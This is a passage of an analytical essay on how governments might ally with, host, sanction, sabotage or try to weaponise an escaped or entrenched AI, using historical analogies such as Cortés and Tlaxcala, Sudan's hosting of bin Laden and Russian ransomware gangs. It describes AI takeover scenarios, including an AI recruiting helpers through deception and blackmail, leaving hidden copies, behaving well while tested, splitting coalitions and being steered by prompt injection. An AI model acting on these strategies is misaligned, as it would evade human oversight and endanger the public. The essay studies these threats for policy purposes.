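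Schweller thinks compatible aims matter more than power or threat when states choose allies. In 1936 Mussolini wanted to dominate the Mediterranean, an aim that Hitler supported and Britain and France did not. An AI that wanted only electricity and chips might seem compatible with almost any government, until it wanted so much of them that people ran short.

Walt's evidence gives some reason to doubt that an AI could win allies by giving them aid. He examined superpower aid to Middle Eastern governments during the Cold War and found that aid by itself had relatively little effect on whom they sided with. However, those governments could often get weapons or loans from the other superpower instead, whereas an AI might have something that nobody else could supply, such as a treatment for a disease.

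A state that sides with a stronger power for gain may also be preparing for the day when that power turns on it. Schweller quotes the historian Roy Douglas, who thought that Stalin's gains from his pact with Hitler also gave him strength to resist Hitler later. A government might accept weapon designs from an AI for the same reason, but it would then be relying on those weapons against the AI that designed them.

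### Enemies at home

In his 1991 theory of omnibalancing, David argued that a leader in what was then called the Third World may side with a hostile foreign power to deal with more dangerous enemies at home, especially if that power is supporting those enemies. One of his cases is Ethiopia in the 1970s, where the military ruler, Mengistu Haile Mariam, was fighting several rebellions and an invasion by Somalia, which the Soviet Union had armed. Mengistu turned to the Soviets, who changed sides and sent him weapons, while Cuba sent troops.

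*Omnibalancing for all*, a doctoral dissertation at Auburn University, proposes three conditions for this behaviour: the leader faces a threat to his hold on power, the state faces a threat from abroad, and the leader lacks the resources to fight both. It predicts that he will appease the lesser threat and concentrate on the one at home. A president who was losing a civil war and couldn't pay his army would meet all three.

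An entrenched AI could help a weak ruler stay in power by paying his soldiers, reading plotters' messages or producing propaganda. It would not need to be nearly as strong as a state to do this, since it would only have to make him stronger than his opponents. It could therefore be useful to him long before it was powerful enough to frighten a strong ruler.

Suppose the president thinks there is a 30% chance that plotters will overthrow and kill him. The AI's help would reduce this to 10%, but he thinks there is a 15% chance that the AI will later do the same. Accepting its help would still lower his total risk to about 24%. A coup might change little for most of his people, but a hostile AI in control of the security service could be a catastrophe for them.

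### Tlaxcala and Cortés

People who write about AI takeover often cite the Spanish conquest of Mexico. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo uses it to argue that a small force with a moderate advantage can conquer a much larger one by recruiting local allies. He says in the essay that he is not a historian.

Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, intending to conquer the Aztec Empire, which had several million people. By the final assault on its capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, by Kokotajlo's figures. Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, and others came from cities that joined later, including Texcoco, which had been one of the empire's ruling partners.

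Tlaxcala was an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded and largely cut off from salt and cotton. The Aztecs had never conquered it, though Kokotajlo describes it as a city that was thinking about rebelling. It fought Cortés in September 1519, failed to destroy his force and then allied with him. The following summer the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, killing many of them, and the survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, which could probably have destroyed them but took them in. According to later Tlaxcalan accounts, its leaders asked for a share of the spoils, control of the neighbouring city of Cholula, a fortress in Tenochtitlan and freedom from tribute in return.

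Historians have to treat both Spanish and Tlaxcalan accounts with care. In *The Aztec Empire*, an article in a student history journal, Gardiner warns that Spanish writers recast a war of exploitation as a just one. The Tlaxcalans were petitioning the Spanish king for privileges, so they had reason to make the original promises sound generous.

Tlaxcala's choice to side with Cortés looks more like balancing than bandwagoning, because in 1519 the Aztecs were the strongest power in the region and Cortés had only a few hundred men. In an online discussion of Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, one commenter points out that the local peoples were hostile to one another and looked for allies against whoever was strongest. A government today might similarly see an entrenched AI as a weak newcomer that could help against a powerful neighbour. But it would not know how far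 the AI could grow, just as Tlaxcala could not have known how many more Spaniards would follow.

Kokotajlo writes that the Spanish later betrayed their allies and broke their treaties with them. The commenter replies that Tlaxcala had favoured status and was treated better. Both accounts are partly true. Tlaxcala kept its own council and came directly under the Spanish Crown, whereas many other towns had to work for individual conquistadors. Some of its people gained the right to ride horses and carry swords. But it paid a yearly tribute in maize, never received Cholula, and lost most of its population to epidemics within about a century.

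Even so, Tlaxcala may have chosen well for itself. The Spaniards eventually also ruled most of the peoples who had stayed neutral or fought for the Aztecs, and usually treated them worse than Tlaxcala. In 1520 the peoples of central Mexico could have destroyed Cortés if they had acted together, but Tlaxcala had no reason to expect the Aztecs to lift their blockade afterwards.

Kokotajlo's second case, Peru, is closer to David's theory. Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as Atahualpa was winning a war against his brother for the Inca throne. Pizarro captured Atahualpa and later killed him. Manco Inca, a young prince whom Atahualpa's generals had hunted, then joined Pizarro, who made him emperor. Manco soon found he was a puppet. He escaped and raised a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the capital.

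The political scientist J. C. Sharman gives a different explanation of European success in *Empires of the Weak* (2019). He argues that between about 1500 and 1800 Europeans had no general military superiority over the peoples they met. In the Americas, small bands of adventurers relied on local allies and on the diseases they brought. In Asia and Africa, Europeans mostly kept to the coasts and deferred to local rulers.

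Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal without help from an epidemic. Sharman thinks the Portuguese succeeded there largely because the great Asian empires cared about land and left the sea to others, which weakens the case. Albuquerque also failed to capture Aden in 1513, so he never closed the Red Sea trade route, although Kokotajlo says he had completed his plan by that year.

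Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the new Aztec emperor within months. In the discussion of his essay, Kokotajlo points out that the disease also struck Cortés's allies, and that a huge army still defended Tenochtitlan when Cortés returned. But he allows that disease may have helped the Spanish dominate their allies after the war.

If Sharman is right, the conquest of Mexico is weak evidence that a small advantage in technology or cunning would let an AI take over. It is stronger evidence that allies would matter, since both he and Kokotajlo consider them crucial to the conquest. An AI would also find plenty of governments that feared or hated their neighbours.

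### Why would a dominant AI pay its debts?

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, describes how AIs bent on overthrowing humanity could recruit people. They could use deception, blackmail and what he calls "genuine promises" to treat their helpers better once the AIs were in charge. The helpers might rent servers and buy property for the AIs, and the authorities might not notice because the property would officially belong to people. Karnofsky also suggests that AIs could make a deal in which a government helps them defend some territory.

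Karnofsky's AIs need this help because people could otherwise shut down the machines they run on. They might not need it for long. He calculates that whoever trained the first AI with roughly human skills could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies could then earn money to pay for more. A government that helped them early might therefore be asking for its reward when they no longer needed its help.

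A government that helps the AI faces a commitment problem, because the AI might not keep its promises once it has the help. The AI could avoid this by delivering its side of the deal first, for example by handing over a cure before it received any servers. But then the AI would have to trust the government, which could take the cure and report the AI to the coalition.

An AI might stay honest for a while to protect its reputation, since cheating one partner would warn the others. Schweller's historical examples suggest that this concern doesn't always restrain conquerors. He argues that the coalition that defeated Napoleon would never have formed if Napoleon hadn't attacked his own allies and neutral states, and that Hitler ruined Germany by attacking the Soviet Union. An AI that calculated better than they did would be a more reliable ally, but only while it still needed partners.

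Tlaxcala received part of its reward because the Spanish Crown had its own reasons to grant it. The Crown wanted loyal subjects who could counterbalance the conquistadors, and later it needed settlers for its northern frontier, where 400 Tlaxcalan families moved in 1591. Tlaxcalan leaders also travelled to Spain to argue their case at court. If a dominant AI's copies all had the same goals, it would contain no rival faction with a reason to take an allied state's side.

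In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein suggest a way for people and AIs to make credible promises. They argue that people and an AI with conflicting goals are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by disabling or destroying the other. A single peace contract wouldn't help, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, the victim couldn't sue. Giving the AI a right not to be switched off wouldn't reliably help either, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it and it would benefit the AI only at their expense.

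Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs some of the rights that companies already have, such as the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People might then give an AI computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. A court could enforce an exchange like this, and both sides would gain from it. Salib and Goldstein argue that the prospect of many more such exchanges would make peace worth more to each side than attacking first.

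A state thinking of changing sides could likewise take payment every month and stop helping if the payments stopped, so it would not have to trust the AI to reward it after a victory. In the worked example, state C needed at least a 71% chance that an AI of strength 80 would keep its promise, and regular payments would lower that threshold. Rights intended to prevent war between people and AIs could therefore also help an AI split a coalition.

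How long the AI would keep trading with a state depends on what it could get by force. Suppose, for illustration, that trade is worth 10 a year to the AI. If it seized the state's power stations and data centres, it would get 12 a year from them but lose 15 once in the fighting. If it values each year at 80% of the year before, trade is worth 50 in total and seizure 45, so it keeps trading. If it values each year at 90% of the year before, trade is worth 100 and seizure 105, so it attacks.

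Patience usually makes agreements more stable, because cheating brings a quick gain and a lasting loss. In this example it makes them less stable, because the AI bears the losses of war once and keeps the gains indefinitely. But if the AI still needed local people to run the power stations, and could get only 8 a year without them, it would keep trading however patient it was.

Much therefore depends on how long people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they will have it for longer than many expect, partly because people may remain better at some valuable tasks after AIs overtake them at most others. Their analysis assumes moderately powerful AIs, and it is much more convincing for an entrenched AI, whose property a court could seize, than for a dominant one, which could ignore the court.

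### The Vassal's Wager

A government that expects AI to decide who is powerful could instead side with a superpower that owns a strong AI. Some writers on the race to build superintelligence call this the *Vassal's Wager*. In this wager, a middle power, meaning a state too small to compete in the race itself, allies with Washington or Beijing and hopes its patron wins.

The wager succeeds only if the patron builds a superintelligence before its rivals, keeps control of it and avoids a major war along the way. Suppose a government thinks its patron has a 50% chance of winning the race, a 70% chance of keeping control if it wins, and an 80% chance of avoiding war if it does both. It would then put the wager's chance of success at 28%. Even if the wager succeeds, the state will have no recourse if its patron later ignores its sovereignty.

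Most governments would still find the wager easier to accept than a deal with an autonomous AI. The patron has a record of keeping or breaking treaties, and other governments already know its diplomats. Many middle powers are already its allies, so they could make the wager by remaining allied. A pact with an autonomous AI would mean breaking with their allies and explaining to their own citizens why they were negotiating with a machine.

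But once the patron has won, its promises raise the same problem as a dominant AI's. Superpowers value allies for things like military bases, soldiers, factories and markets, and a superintelligence might make many of these unnecessary. An ally would do better to bargain earlier, while it still has something the patron needs. For example, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips is Dutch, so the Netherlands could ask for a share in controlling the patron's AI before those machines are used to help build it.

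If a patron state lost control of the AI, its ally might find copies of the AI in data centres the two countries shared. The ally would then have to decide whether to resist the AI or make a deal with it, and the patron it had relied on for protection might be unable to help.

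## Why might a state host an AI that others want shut down?

A government that finds copies of an AI in a data centre on its territory is already hosting it. Other governments may want the machines switched off at once, but the AI may be paying well for them and could offer more.

### What each side would get

An entrenched AI needs computing power, electricity and a legal owner whose name can go on contracts. The owner may be the easiest of these to get. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that a person could found a limited liability company, agree that a computer program will run it, and then withdraw, leaving a company with no human members. If courts allowed this, which some lawyers doubt, the program could own property and sign contracts through the company. *Human Indignity* (Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, who found that some places will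 register a company in an hour for seventy dollars.

A friendly government can refuse foreign requests to seize an AI's servers, keep them running during power shortages and tell its police to leave them alone. A company can rent servers to the AI, but it can't stop a judge from ordering a raid.

In return, the host might want money. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, point out that North Korea has taken billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and they expect that an advanced AI on the loose could do the same. A poor government might not ask where the rent came from. The AI might also repair the host's computer networks or run its tax system. (Some hosts would want to aim it at their rivals, which raises problems of its own.)

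Hosting the AI would also give a small country leverage, because governments that had never consulted it about AI would now have to. The country could even offer to give up the AI in exchange for money or concessions. An AI that understood this would probably avoid relying on a single host.

### How a government becomes a host

Governments have often sheltered terrorists, either by helping them or by choosing not to stop them. In *Passive Sponsors of Terrorism*, Byman (2005) calls a government an *active sponsor* if it deliberately helps a group, for example with money, weapons or a refuge. A *passive sponsor* gives no help but knowingly lets the group raise money, recruit or take refuge, although it could stop this or has chosen not to acquire the means. Byman excludes governments that don't know about these activities or that try to stop them and fail.

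In *deliberate hosting*, the government would supply the machines or make a deal with the AI. In *tolerated hosting*, it would know that a company in the country was renting machines to the AI but do nothing. In *unknowing hosting*, it would not know that the AI was there.

A government that tolerates a group can claim that it didn't know about the group or couldn't stop it, according to a study published by Brookings (2016). By the study's account, it is hard to tell Yemen, which chose not to act against terrorists, from Jordan, where terrorist cells survived a fierce campaign against them. The excuse would be more believable for an AI, since few governments know what programs run in their data centres. But Byman's definition also covers governments that choose not to find out. Before 2001 Saudi Arabia didn't supervise its charities, and some of their money reached al-Qaeda. A country that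 never required its data centres to verify their customers' identities would be in a similar position.

If a state doesn't know it is hosting the AI, another government could tell it where the AI is. Doing so would reveal how that government knew, and might alert the AI. But a host that did nothing after being told would be tolerating the AI.

A home state could also lose control of an AI and still be able to shut down the machines on its own territory, but refuse because its economy relied on them. This case has no close parallel in terrorism. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a country could get into this position. Firms adopt AI because their competitors do, people lose the skills to manage without it, and eventually switching it off would cut off their livelihoods.

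Suppose a shutdown would cost the host country 1% of its national income in the first year, and other states threaten sanctions that would cost it 5%. The country should comply. If five years later the AI runs the country's banks and hospitals and a shutdown would cost 20%, the same threat no longer works, because the sanctions would cost less than the shutdown.

The state hosting an AI might also be too important for others to threaten. According to Byman, the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, got most of its weapons from the United States for almost two decades. American law also protected some IRA killers because their crimes were political. Britain could hardly bomb or sanction its main ally, but its complaints embarrassed Ronald Reagan's government because it had presented itself as a firm enemy of terrorism. If the United States refused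 to shut down an AI, its allies might also have to rely on embarrassing it.

### Sudan, the Taliban and Russia

Osama bin Laden moved to Sudan in 1991 after an invitation from Hassan al-Turabi, an Islamist leader whose party had recently seized power. According to the 9/11 Commission (2004), bin Laden agreed to build roads and help the government fight separatists in the south, and in return could use Sudan as a base for his businesses and for preparing holy war. He built a highway from Khartoum to the Red Sea coast.

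Sudan came under growing pressure for hosting him and other militants. In 1993 the United States named Sudan a state sponsor of terrorism, which brought economic sanctions. In June 1995 gunmen who had been living in Sudan tried to kill Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, and Sudan refused to hand over three suspects. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions the following April. Libya and other neighbours also wanted Sudan to stop sheltering their enemies. Meanwhile, supporters of President Omar al-Bashir were pushing Turabi's people aside.

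In February 1996 Sudanese officials began asking Washington what would ease the pressure on their government. They offered to send bin Laden home to Saudi Arabia if the Saudis would pardon him, but the Saudis refused. Former Sudanese officials later claimed that they had also offered him to the United States, but the 9/11 Commission staff's *Diplomacy* found no reliable evidence of this. Bin Laden left for Afghanistan on 19 May. A captured al-Qaeda member said that Sudan seized all of bin Laden's property there.

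Sudan got little for giving up bin Laden. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *New Secrets Revealed about Bin Laden’s Years in Sudan*, he said as he left that his departure wouldn't solve Sudan's problems with the Americans. The United States imposed broader sanctions in 1997, partly over Sudan's civil war. In August 1998 it fired cruise missiles at a medicine factory in Khartoum that it linked to bin Laden and chemical weapons.

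The Taliban, who took Kabul in September 1996, gained money and military help from Osama bin Laden. By later American estimates, he gave them $10 million to $20 million a year, and his Arab fighters served in their civil war. Two days before the attacks of 11 September 2001, his men killed Ahmad Shah Massoud, the Taliban's most dangerous opponent. When an American envoy asked the Taliban to give bin Laden up in April 1998, they answered that they did not control him and that he was no threat to the United States.

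In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, and the United States fired cruise missiles at bin Laden's camps. Byman argues that the strikes made him a hero and left the Taliban more committed to him, since expelling him would have made them look like American and Saudi stooges. But according to UPI (2004), a 9/11 Commission investigator told a public hearing that American intelligence from that autumn showed Taliban leaders arguing over whether bin Laden could stay. Both accounts may be right, since the strikes could have frightened some leaders while making it harder for any of them to give in publicly.

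The UN imposed sanctions on the Taliban in 1999 and tightened them in 2000, but only three countries had ever recognised their government, so they had few foreign ties to lose. After the September 11 attacks, President Bush told the Taliban to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders or share their fate. A council of Afghan clerics suggested asking bin Laden to leave voluntarily. The Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, would not force him out, and told an American radio station that the prestige of Islam was at stake. American bombing began on 7 October. A week later a Taliban minister offered to discuss sending bin Laden to a third country if the bombing stopped, and Bush refused. By mid-December the Taliban had lost every major city.

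Russia hosts ransomware gangs, criminals who break into an organisation's computers, scramble its files and demand payment to restore them. Several gangs have written programs that skip computers whose language is set to Russian, and in return the Russian police have mostly left such gangs alone. The government gives up almost nothing in this arrangement, which brings in foreign money, harms rival countries and gives the intelligence services a pool of skilled hackers. The US Treasury has said that the leader of one gang, Evil Corp, worked for Russia's security service, the FSB. If so, Russia has sometimes actively sponsored the gangs as well as tolerating them.

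In May 2021 a ransomware attack by a gang called DarkSide led to the shutdown of a pipeline that carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. President Biden said he had no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that it had some responsibility to deal with the gang. In June he gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that hackers were to leave alone, and he later warned of consequences. The following January the FSB arrested 14 alleged members of another gang, REvil, and said it had done so at America's request. Weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and cooperation collapsed. Russia soon faced such heavy sanctions over the war that the threat of more over ransomware meant little, and no government was going to bomb a nuclear power over ransomware.

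Sudan's rulers were divided and wanted better relations with the outside world. The Taliban had one leader, who cared more about his religious standing than about foreign ties. Russia was too strong to attack, and it also helped that the gangs left Russia alone. Byman finds that passive sponsors change course when outside pressure grows, the public turns against the group, or the group threatens the host. Saudi Arabia cooperated more with the United States after September 2001, but its real crackdown came after attacks at home killed 34 people in May 2003.

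An AI could follow the example of ransomware gangs that avoid harming their host country. It could also win public support by keeping electricity bills low or staffing clinics. The host government would then face less public pressure to give it up.

### Sanctions and chips

Byman recommends embarrassing the host first, then imposing symbolic penalties such as travel bans on its leaders, and only then serious economic sanctions. The host must know exactly what it has to do to end the penalties. He also warns that too much pressure may turn a passive sponsor into an active one. Its leaders may fear their own people more than they fear foreigners, and may win support at home by resisting foreign pressure. A government that had merely tolerated an AI might respond to sanctions by asking the AI to help evade them.

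Byman suggests giving training and equipment to hosts that want to act but can't. Sending engineers to search a poor country's data centres might achieve more than cutting off its trade.

A state that hosted an AI would also risk losing access to computer chips, a threat that Sudan and the Taliban did not face. Few companies can make the most advanced ones. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to license every sale and track where each chip goes. They also propose chips that check their own location and stop working unless the supplier regularly renews their authorisation. Timing signals from known places could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

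With chips like these, a coalition could disable much of a host's computing power without sending aircraft, but it would also disable the hospitals and banks that used the same chips. Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that the controls would be perfect, and a determined host or a clever AI would look for ways around them. Without such controls, stopping chip sales would work slowly, because the host could keep using its existing chips for years.

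### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some governments might turn to sabotage instead of waiting for sanctions to work. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will sabotage any rival's AI project that looks likely to produce a superintelligence, because the system would threaten their survival whether the rival kept control of it or lost it. They call the result *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's *mutual assured destruction*, in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

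In one imagined escalation, a state would begin by spying on the project. It might then secretly corrupt the training data or pay insiders to tamper with the model, and after that launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling system or power supply. Missile strikes would come later, and a wider conflict last.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because large data centres are easy to damage and hard to protect. Burying one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building it on the surface. A government that expects sabotage should therefore hesitate to race. To keep the threat from causing a war, they recommend that states agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial data centre.

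If they are right, a home state that left an uncontrolled AI running could expect its rivals to attack the machines it ran on. Mazarr raises serious objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND. He argues that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that spies could reliably tell how far a rival had got, or that there is any clear point at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and a misreading could start a war.

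In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims about an American project and a Chinese response. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect a superintelligence controlled by the United States alone to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay the project by at least six months and, if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold. He calls the claims "largely independent", though he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to hit back hard.

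Both critics are discussing a race between states. Once an AI has escaped, Mazarr's objection that it is hard to know when to act becomes weaker, since an AI that has broken into foreign power stations leaves less room for argument than a training project that may or may not be close to success. The objection that it is hard to know what to hit becomes stronger, since the AI would not be confined to one huge data centre. A missile strike might destroy only one copy and start a war with the host state.

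MAIM is meant to threaten the government in charge into stopping before anyone builds the dangerous system. After an escape, the threat could still persuade a host to shut down its machines, but it could not make the AI come back.

Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI development, and to make their own societies harder to damage. Better-protected power grids and hospitals would help against an AI whichever country hosted it. He also recommends hiding and dispersing AI data centres so that an enemy could not destroy them all, but this would make the centres harder to search if an AI got into them.

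### Using force in a country that has not agreed to it

The UN Charter forbids states to use force on one another's territory. The main exceptions are when the state concerned consents, the Security Council authorises the force, or the state using it is defending itself against an armed attack. Under the *unwilling or unable* doctrine, self-defence also allows a state to strike an armed group in another country without permission if that country's government won't or can't stop the group from attacking.

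Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* cites an early use of this reasoning. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamship supplying rebels in Canada. A British envoy later justified the raid by pointing out that an American militia regiment had stood by while the rebels fired on British territory.

The United States has relied on the doctrine often since 2001, including to justify bombing the Islamic State group in Syria. A 2016 survey that Terranova cites found that ten states had explicitly endorsed it and three more had implied support. Syria, Cuba, Venezuela and Ecuador were among those that rejected it, mainly because it lets the attacking state decide for itself whether the host is unwilling or unable. Governments also change their positions when it suits them. Russia used the argument in 2002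 about Chechen fighters in Georgia, but in 2014 it said that strikes in Syria were unlawful without Syria's consent or the Security Council's approval.

For an AI, the first difficulty is whether there has been an armed attack. By the standard Terranova uses, a cyberattack counts as one if it kills or seriously injures people or significantly damages property. Escaped agents that stole some files would fall well short of that. So would an entrenched AI that rented computers and paid its bills, however worried other governments were about its future. Lawyers would also have to decide whether a doctrine about groups of people covers an AI acting on its own behalf.

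Terranova, writing about people who use AI as a weapon, fears that poor countries would be the least able to stop them and so would suffer the most strikes. She suggests dropping "unable" from the "unwilling or unable" doctrine where AI is concerned, so that a country that was trying to help could not be attacked for failing. The case for her proposal is even stronger with an entrenched AI, because rich countries might not be able to find every copy either. If inability justified force, nearly every state could claim a right to attack nearly every other. But without "unable", the doctrine would give a victim no right to strike machines that were attacking its hospitals if the host couldn't find them and wouldn't let foreigners in. The victim might argue that a host which refused help had become unwilling.

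### A guest that could leave copies behind

An AI could move to another country and leave copies behind, whereas bin Laden was gone from Sudan once he left. A host could hand over every machine it knew about and still have a copy running in an office basement. LoPucki describes a legal version of the problem. If a computer program owns a company in each of three countries, one court can close the first company and another can seize the second's property, but the third is unaffected.

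Expulsion might still hurt the AI. Bin Laden arrived in Afghanistan without most of his money and needed about two years to recover. An AI that lost its largest data centre might have to run fewer copies or work more slowly for months. But the host would find it hard to prove that it had complied, and would gain less by trying.

Suppose hosting brings a government 2 a year and sanctions cost it 5 a year. If it keeps the AI, it loses 3. If it expels the AI, it loses nothing if the sanctions end and 5 if they continue. Expelling the AI makes sense only if the government sees more than a 40% chance that the sanctions will end. Sudan's experience might make it doubt that the chance is that high. The chance may seem lower still if accusers can say the government is hiding a copy and it has no way to show otherwise. A coalition could improve the odds by lifting sanctions in return for steps the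 host can show it has taken, such as opening its data centres to inspectors and checking the identity of their customers.

A host government might be unable to comply with foreign demands to shut an AI down. Bin Laden's money and fighters gave him influence over the Taliban, but he did not run Afghanistan's electricity or read its leaders' messages. An AI that managed a country's power grid and payments might respond to an eviction order by blacking out the capital, or by paying officers to ignore the order. Foreign states would then be threatening a government that could no longer do what they demanded, and a strike on the data centres might be the only form of pressure left.

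A careful host could confine the AI to one building, away from government networks, with staff ready to cut the power. The host would then gain much less, because the AI could not repair networks or run a tax system from there. The AI would have little reason to accept such terms unless it was desperate or already had copies elsewhere. The governments that most needed its help would be the most likely to give it wider access, and many of them would be among the least able to take that access back.

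## Could a state turn an uncontrolled AI against its rivals?

A government that has found an AI on its own or a neighbour's machines may want to use it as a weapon against a rival. The government could steer the AI towards the rival by bribing it or feeding it false information. It could also capture a copy and put it to work for its own intelligence service. Even without any influence over the AI, it could exploit the disorder, for example by seizing disputed territory while the rival's power stations are down.

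### Bait and bleed

Great powers have long hoped that somebody else would weaken their rivals. John Mearsheimer named two strategies of this kind in a 2001 book. In *bait and bleed*, a state provokes two rivals into a long war with each other and stays out of it. In *bloodletting*, the rivals are already fighting, and the state tries to make their war longer and more costly. America Magazine's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2002), a review of the book, lists both with war, blackmail and buck-passing as ways states try to shift the balance of power.

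In 1791 Catherine the Great of Russia said she was racking her brains for a way to push Austria and Prussia into French affairs, so that she would have her hands free. Both were at war with France by the following summer, though for their own reasons. By then Russian troops had entered Poland. In 1941 Harry Truman, then a senator, proposed that the United States help Russia if Germany was winning and Germany if Russia was winning, so that each would kill as many of the other's people as possible.

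Steering an AI towards a rival resembles bait and bleed, except that one of the fighters is a machine. Exploiting the disorder becomes bloodletting if the state also tries to keep the AI and the rival fighting. Capturing a copy of the AI resembles neither strategy, because the state would be attacking with its own weapon.

Mearsheimer thinks bait and bleed rarely works, because rivals are hard to trick into a war they would not otherwise fight, and one of them may win quickly and come out stronger. A quick victory seems more dangerous if the winner is an AI. If the AI won by taking over the rival's data centres, the state that had set it on the rival would face an AI with far more computing power than before.

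### What sponsors of rebels gain and lose

States have much more experience sponsoring rebels than directing AI. *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (Salehyan, 2010) uses data on 285 rebel groups active since 1945. Of these, 134 had an explicit or widely accepted link with a foreign government when their war began, and another 30 allegedly had one.

He explains such sponsorship with *principal–agent theory*, which describes what happens when one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) to do a job. The sponsor saves money and its own soldiers' lives, and the rebels know the country better than the sponsor's army would. The sponsor can also deny involvement, and other governments tend to object less. When Colombia raided a rebel camp in Ecuador in 2008, governments in the region promptly condemned the raid, but not Venezuela and Ecuador, despite evidence that they had supported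 the rebels.

In return, the sponsor gives up some control. It may pick the wrong group, because it can't know beforehand how competent or loyal the rebels are. Once it has armed them, they may waste the weapons, attack targets it wanted them to leave alone, or turn on it. Rwanda armed Laurent Kabila's rebels against the ruler of Zaire, who was equipping Rwandan rebels. Kabila won, expelled his Rwandan advisers and then armed the same Rwandan rebels himself. Salehyan presents his account as a framework for later research, and his examples don't show how often sponsorship goes wrong.

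Pakistan's dealings with the Taliban show how a state can gain from sponsoring a group and still lose control of it. From 1994 Pakistan's military intelligence service gave the Taliban money, fuel and advisers, hoping for a friendly government in Kabul that would keep Indian influence out. The Taliban took Kabul in 1996, but they never accepted Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. In March 2001 they blew up the giant Buddhas of Bamiyan, although a Pakistani minister had travelled to Kandahar to plead with them not to.

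After the September 11 attacks, Pakistan officially joined the American campaign, while the Taliban's leaders regrouped on its territory. Pakistan denied helping them and received billions of dollars in American aid. It also kept some power over the Taliban. In 2010, Pakistani agents arrested the group's second-in-command, who had reportedly been in contact with the Afghan government.

Much of that power disappeared in August 2021, when the Taliban retook Kabul and no longer needed a refuge. The Pakistani Taliban, an allied movement that fights Pakistan's government, then stepped up its attacks. Pakistan accused the Afghan Taliban of sheltering the group, which they denied. In October 2025 Pakistan carried out air strikes in Afghanistan, and the two countries' forces fought along the border.

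An entrenched AI might leave a sponsor in the same position sooner. The sponsor could influence the AI while it needed the sponsor's machines, but would lose that influence as the AI acquired machines elsewhere.

### Why an AI would be harder to control

Salehyan describes how sponsors try to control rebels by choosing them carefully, watching them and threatening to punish them. All three methods would be weaker against an AI whose aims nobody knows.

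States often choose rebels who share their language or religion, or test their commitment through long training. In the 1960s, Cuba sent Che Guevara to the Congo to help Laurent Kabila. Guevara decided that Kabila was too fond of drink and women, and advised against backing him. An AI has no ethnic kin and no comparable past, and it might behave well throughout a trial period because it knew it was being tested.

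Sponsors monitor rebels by placing advisers in rebel units or relying on complaints from civilians. An AI could use one copy to answer the sponsor's officers while other copies did something else abroad. Complaints from victims would still reach the sponsor, but only after the damage was done.

Sponsors usually punish disobedient rebels by cutting off their supplies. Salehyan notes that a sponsor may therefore give rebels enough to survive but too little to win. This works less well with a stolen password or an undisclosed flaw in common software than with ammunition, which runs out. The AI could keep a copy of either, and could use the flaw against the sponsor, which probably runs the same software. Rebels with several patrons also have less to fear from losing one, and an AI could similarly avoid depending on one state by renting machines in many countries.

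The attacks may also give the sponsor no bargaining power. Salehyan points out that a target has no reason to make concessions unless the sponsor can call off the rebels. Likewise, a state that set an AI on its rival could not trade a ceasefire for concessions if it could not stop the AI.

Escaped agents might be easier to steer than an entrenched AI, because nobody would have to bargain with them. A government could use *prompt injection*, which means planting text that an AI model mistakes for instructions. For example, it could tell the agents, in a file they would read, that what they were looking for was on a rival's server. But the rival could use the same method to send them back.

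Even software with no aims of its own can spread beyond the control of the state that releases it. In June 2017 hackers distributed NotPetya, a destructive program, through updates to Ukrainian accounting software. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Within hours the program spread to companies around the world, including Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. American officials later put the damage at about $10 billion.

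### Control or deniability

If a state could use AI agents of its own, the main reason to use an uncontrolled AI instead would probably be deniability. Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl (2021), in *Indirect Governance at War*, distinguish sponsors that direct rebels closely from those that support them at arm's length, which have less control but can more plausibly deny responsibility. A state steering an uncontrolled AI would nearly always be at arm's length, because it couldn't give the AI orders.

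Suppose, for illustration, that damaging a rival is worth 10 to a state, and that the state loses 20 if the attack spreads back to its own networks. It can use its own agents or steer an uncontrolled AI, which is harder to contain but also harder to trace.

| | Own agents | Uncontrolled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attack spreads back | 5% | 30% |
| Chance that the rival traces it and retaliates | 50% | 10% |
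| Expected gain if retaliation costs 10 | 4 | 3 |
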